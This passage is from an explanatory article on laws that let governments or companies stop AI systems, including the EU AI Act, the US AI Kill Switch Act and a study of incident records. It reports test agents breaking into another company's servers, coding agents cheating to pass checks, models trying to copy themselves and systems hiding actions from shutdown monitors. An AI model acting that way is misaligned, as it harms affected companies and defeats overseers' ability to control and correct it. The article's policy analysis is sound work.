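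Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed this part of the Act to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*). Even then, an agent that tidies an inbox or orders stock will not usually count as high-risk, because the category depends on a system's purpose, not on how independently it acts.

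The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out a different power, which already applies. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but its AI Office does not publish whether it has done so. The wording concerns models on the market, and the main model in the July incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never offered to anyone, so withdrawing it from the market would have had no effect.

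South Korean law also has an "emergency shutdown" rule for what it calls intelligent information services, in Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Perez notes that the provision operates only on an agency's request. An agency has to know about a problem before it can request a shutdown, and in July even the company under attack could not have told an agency whose agents to stop.

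### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no equivalent law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The text Lieu posted is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so he must have begun drafting it for other reasons, although news reports presented the bill as a response to the attack.

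The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off all users or selected ones, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps after deciding that one of the following had occurred:

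- Somebody or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- The system hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

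After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then check the company's compliance by audit or inspection. Few stop orders to AI agents are confirmed this carefully.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks of income from the model. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day, and might pay rather than obey while it fought the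 order in court.

The bill's grounds are too narrow in one way and too wide in another. They exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might exclude the July attack because it grew out of a structured test. A lawyer could argue that agents inside another company's servers are no longer being tested, but the bill is unclear on this. The last ground is too wide because it doesn't require any damage. Read literally, it covers a coding agent that cheats to make its program pass a check, which models do fairly often.

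The bill might not have covered the June directive either. Getting round a model's filters is misuse by the user, and none of the four grounds covers that unless the model also hid something or pursued a goal of its own. The Next Web reported that the bill was still in committee in early September, and the October version of Perez's article records no federal law.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

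For *The Law of Stop*, Perez collected about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. Two language models from rival companies separately classified each one under rules he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system.

When somebody could have stopped a system but did not, the models recorded what was missing. It was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, while in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents it was mostly the technical means. In the first group, somebody had a practical way to intervene but no clear right to use it. A new legal power would therefore do little for vehicles, robots and agents unless the law also required manufacturers to build in a way to stop them. The US Congress imposed this kind of requirement on railways in 1893,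 when it required trains to have brakes that the driver could work from the engine.

The two events of 2026 fit this division between authority and means badly. OpenAI had both the authority and the means to end its test on 27 June, but had not judged that it should. Perez's wider theory covers this, because it also includes the questions of what evidence is enough to justify a stop and whose knowledge counts.

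The 80% figure does not mean that 970 stop orders failed. In many cases nobody sent one, and a single biased decision may be over before anyone could. The database also includes only reported harms, so it may omit systems that their operators stopped early enough to prevent harm.

Using language models as coders adds further uncertainty. They can use only what a report mentions, and a journalist writing about a crash may leave out that the company suspended its cars the next day. If reports omit one stop in three, a true rate of 30% would look like 20%. Using two models helps with careless mistakes, because if each misreads one report in ten at random, both will misread the same one only once in a hundred. But if an unclear report misleads both, they will agree on the wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The finding about authority and means is less secure than the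 80%, because it rests on guesses about what would have been needed to stop a system, while whether the system was stopped is a matter of fact.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, treaties and other instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover preservation, but it too sets no conditions for resuming. Resuming took longer than any other part of the June episode.

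### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The main argument for such a power is that the harm from an AI system often falls on people who have no control over it. Hugging Face could not have ended OpenAI's test, and a company with a profitable model may be slow to withdraw it to protect strangers. Another argument, illustrated by the June directive, is that a government that is worried enough will stop a model anyway, under whatever law is available. The directive used export controls, which gave Anthropic no clear process and no published reasons. OpenAI also delayed a model that month at the government's request, under a voluntary agreement. A statute could at least set grounds, deadlines and a right of appeal.

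The bill's power to order a stop would have done little in July, however, because nobody outside OpenAI knew where the agents came from until 20 July, and by then OpenAI was already stopping them. The bill's duty to report incidents would have been more useful, but it allows 15 days for a report. If the 15 days ran from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

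An official may also order a stop by mistake, or to punish a company that has displeased the government. The bill sends the first appeal to the official who gave the order, and the order stays in force during that appeal. A stop would also hurt businesses that rely on the model, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and whether to require a switch to a backup or an earlier version.

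A time limit would help more. Suppose a stop costs a model's users a total of $20 million a day and might prevent a $1 billion attack. A one-day stop is worth the cost if its chance of preventing the attack is above 2%, but a 19-day stop is worth it only if that chance is above 38%. An order could therefore work like a lease, expiring after a few days unless the government published its evidence and renewed it. A government with weak evidence would then find it hard to keep a model off the market for long.

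Attackers might also want to use the power. A forged order could take a service away from hundreds of millions of people, and the bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. As long as orders arrive as letters to a company's lawyers, the company can probably verify them by telephoning the department. The required shutdown mechanism is a more attractive target, because an attacker who broke into it would not need an order. The White House's June memorandum on military AI treats a supplier's ability to disable a system as a danger for a similar reason. The bill has no exception for models that the armed forces use, so a company that supplies the armed forces might have to keep an off switch under the bill and remove it under the memorandum.

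DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the bill would still depend on the cooperation of private companies. It would, because the order goes to the company and the company's staff carry it out. Anthropic obeyed in June while disagreeing publicly, so orders can work on a large company with much to lose. Getting information may be harder. When two members of Congress asked OpenAI for the logs of the July incident, it described its plans for automatic shutdown but did not send the logs. The bill would let the Secretary subpoena documents.

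An order to a developer cannot stop a copy of its model that runs on somebody else's computers. Hugging Face's investigation depended on such a copy. Commercial models' safety filters had rejected its requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. The developer of GLM-5.2 could not have switched that copy off, even if a government had ordered it to. The same would be true of a stolen model, or of one that had copied itself elsewhere. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves.

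For these cases, Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure that would let an authority order a cloud company to cut off the machines running the model. This would reach more copies than an order to the developer, and chips that need an operating licence might make it possible to reach still more. But a model on a privately owned computer in a country that does not cooperate would remain out of reach, and its victims would have to shut it out of their own systems, as Hugging Face did.
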